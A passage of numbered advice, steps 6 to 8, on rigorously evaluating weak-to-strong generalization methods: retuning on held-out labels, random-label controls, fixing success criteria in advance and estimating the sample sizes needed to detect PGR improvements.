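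6. **Run the method before and after retuning.** Retune on labelled examples that are separate from the final test, and give the baselines the same number of tries. The difference between the two scores shows how much the method depends on labels that a real user might not have.

7. **Check what the method relies on.** Record the strong model's zero-shot accuracy, the size of its preference margins and how often it agrees with the teacher. Repeat one run with random labels in place of the teacher's. If PGR hardly changes, the method will probably fail wherever the strong model's own answers are poor.

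8. **Decide in advance what counts as success, and publish every result.** A sensible standard is to beat both the untrained student and the best baseline by at least two standard errors on each dataset. With a 20-point gap and two models that differ in correctness on 10% of questions, detecting an improvement of 0.1 in PGR takes about 1,000 questions, before allowing for differences between seeds.
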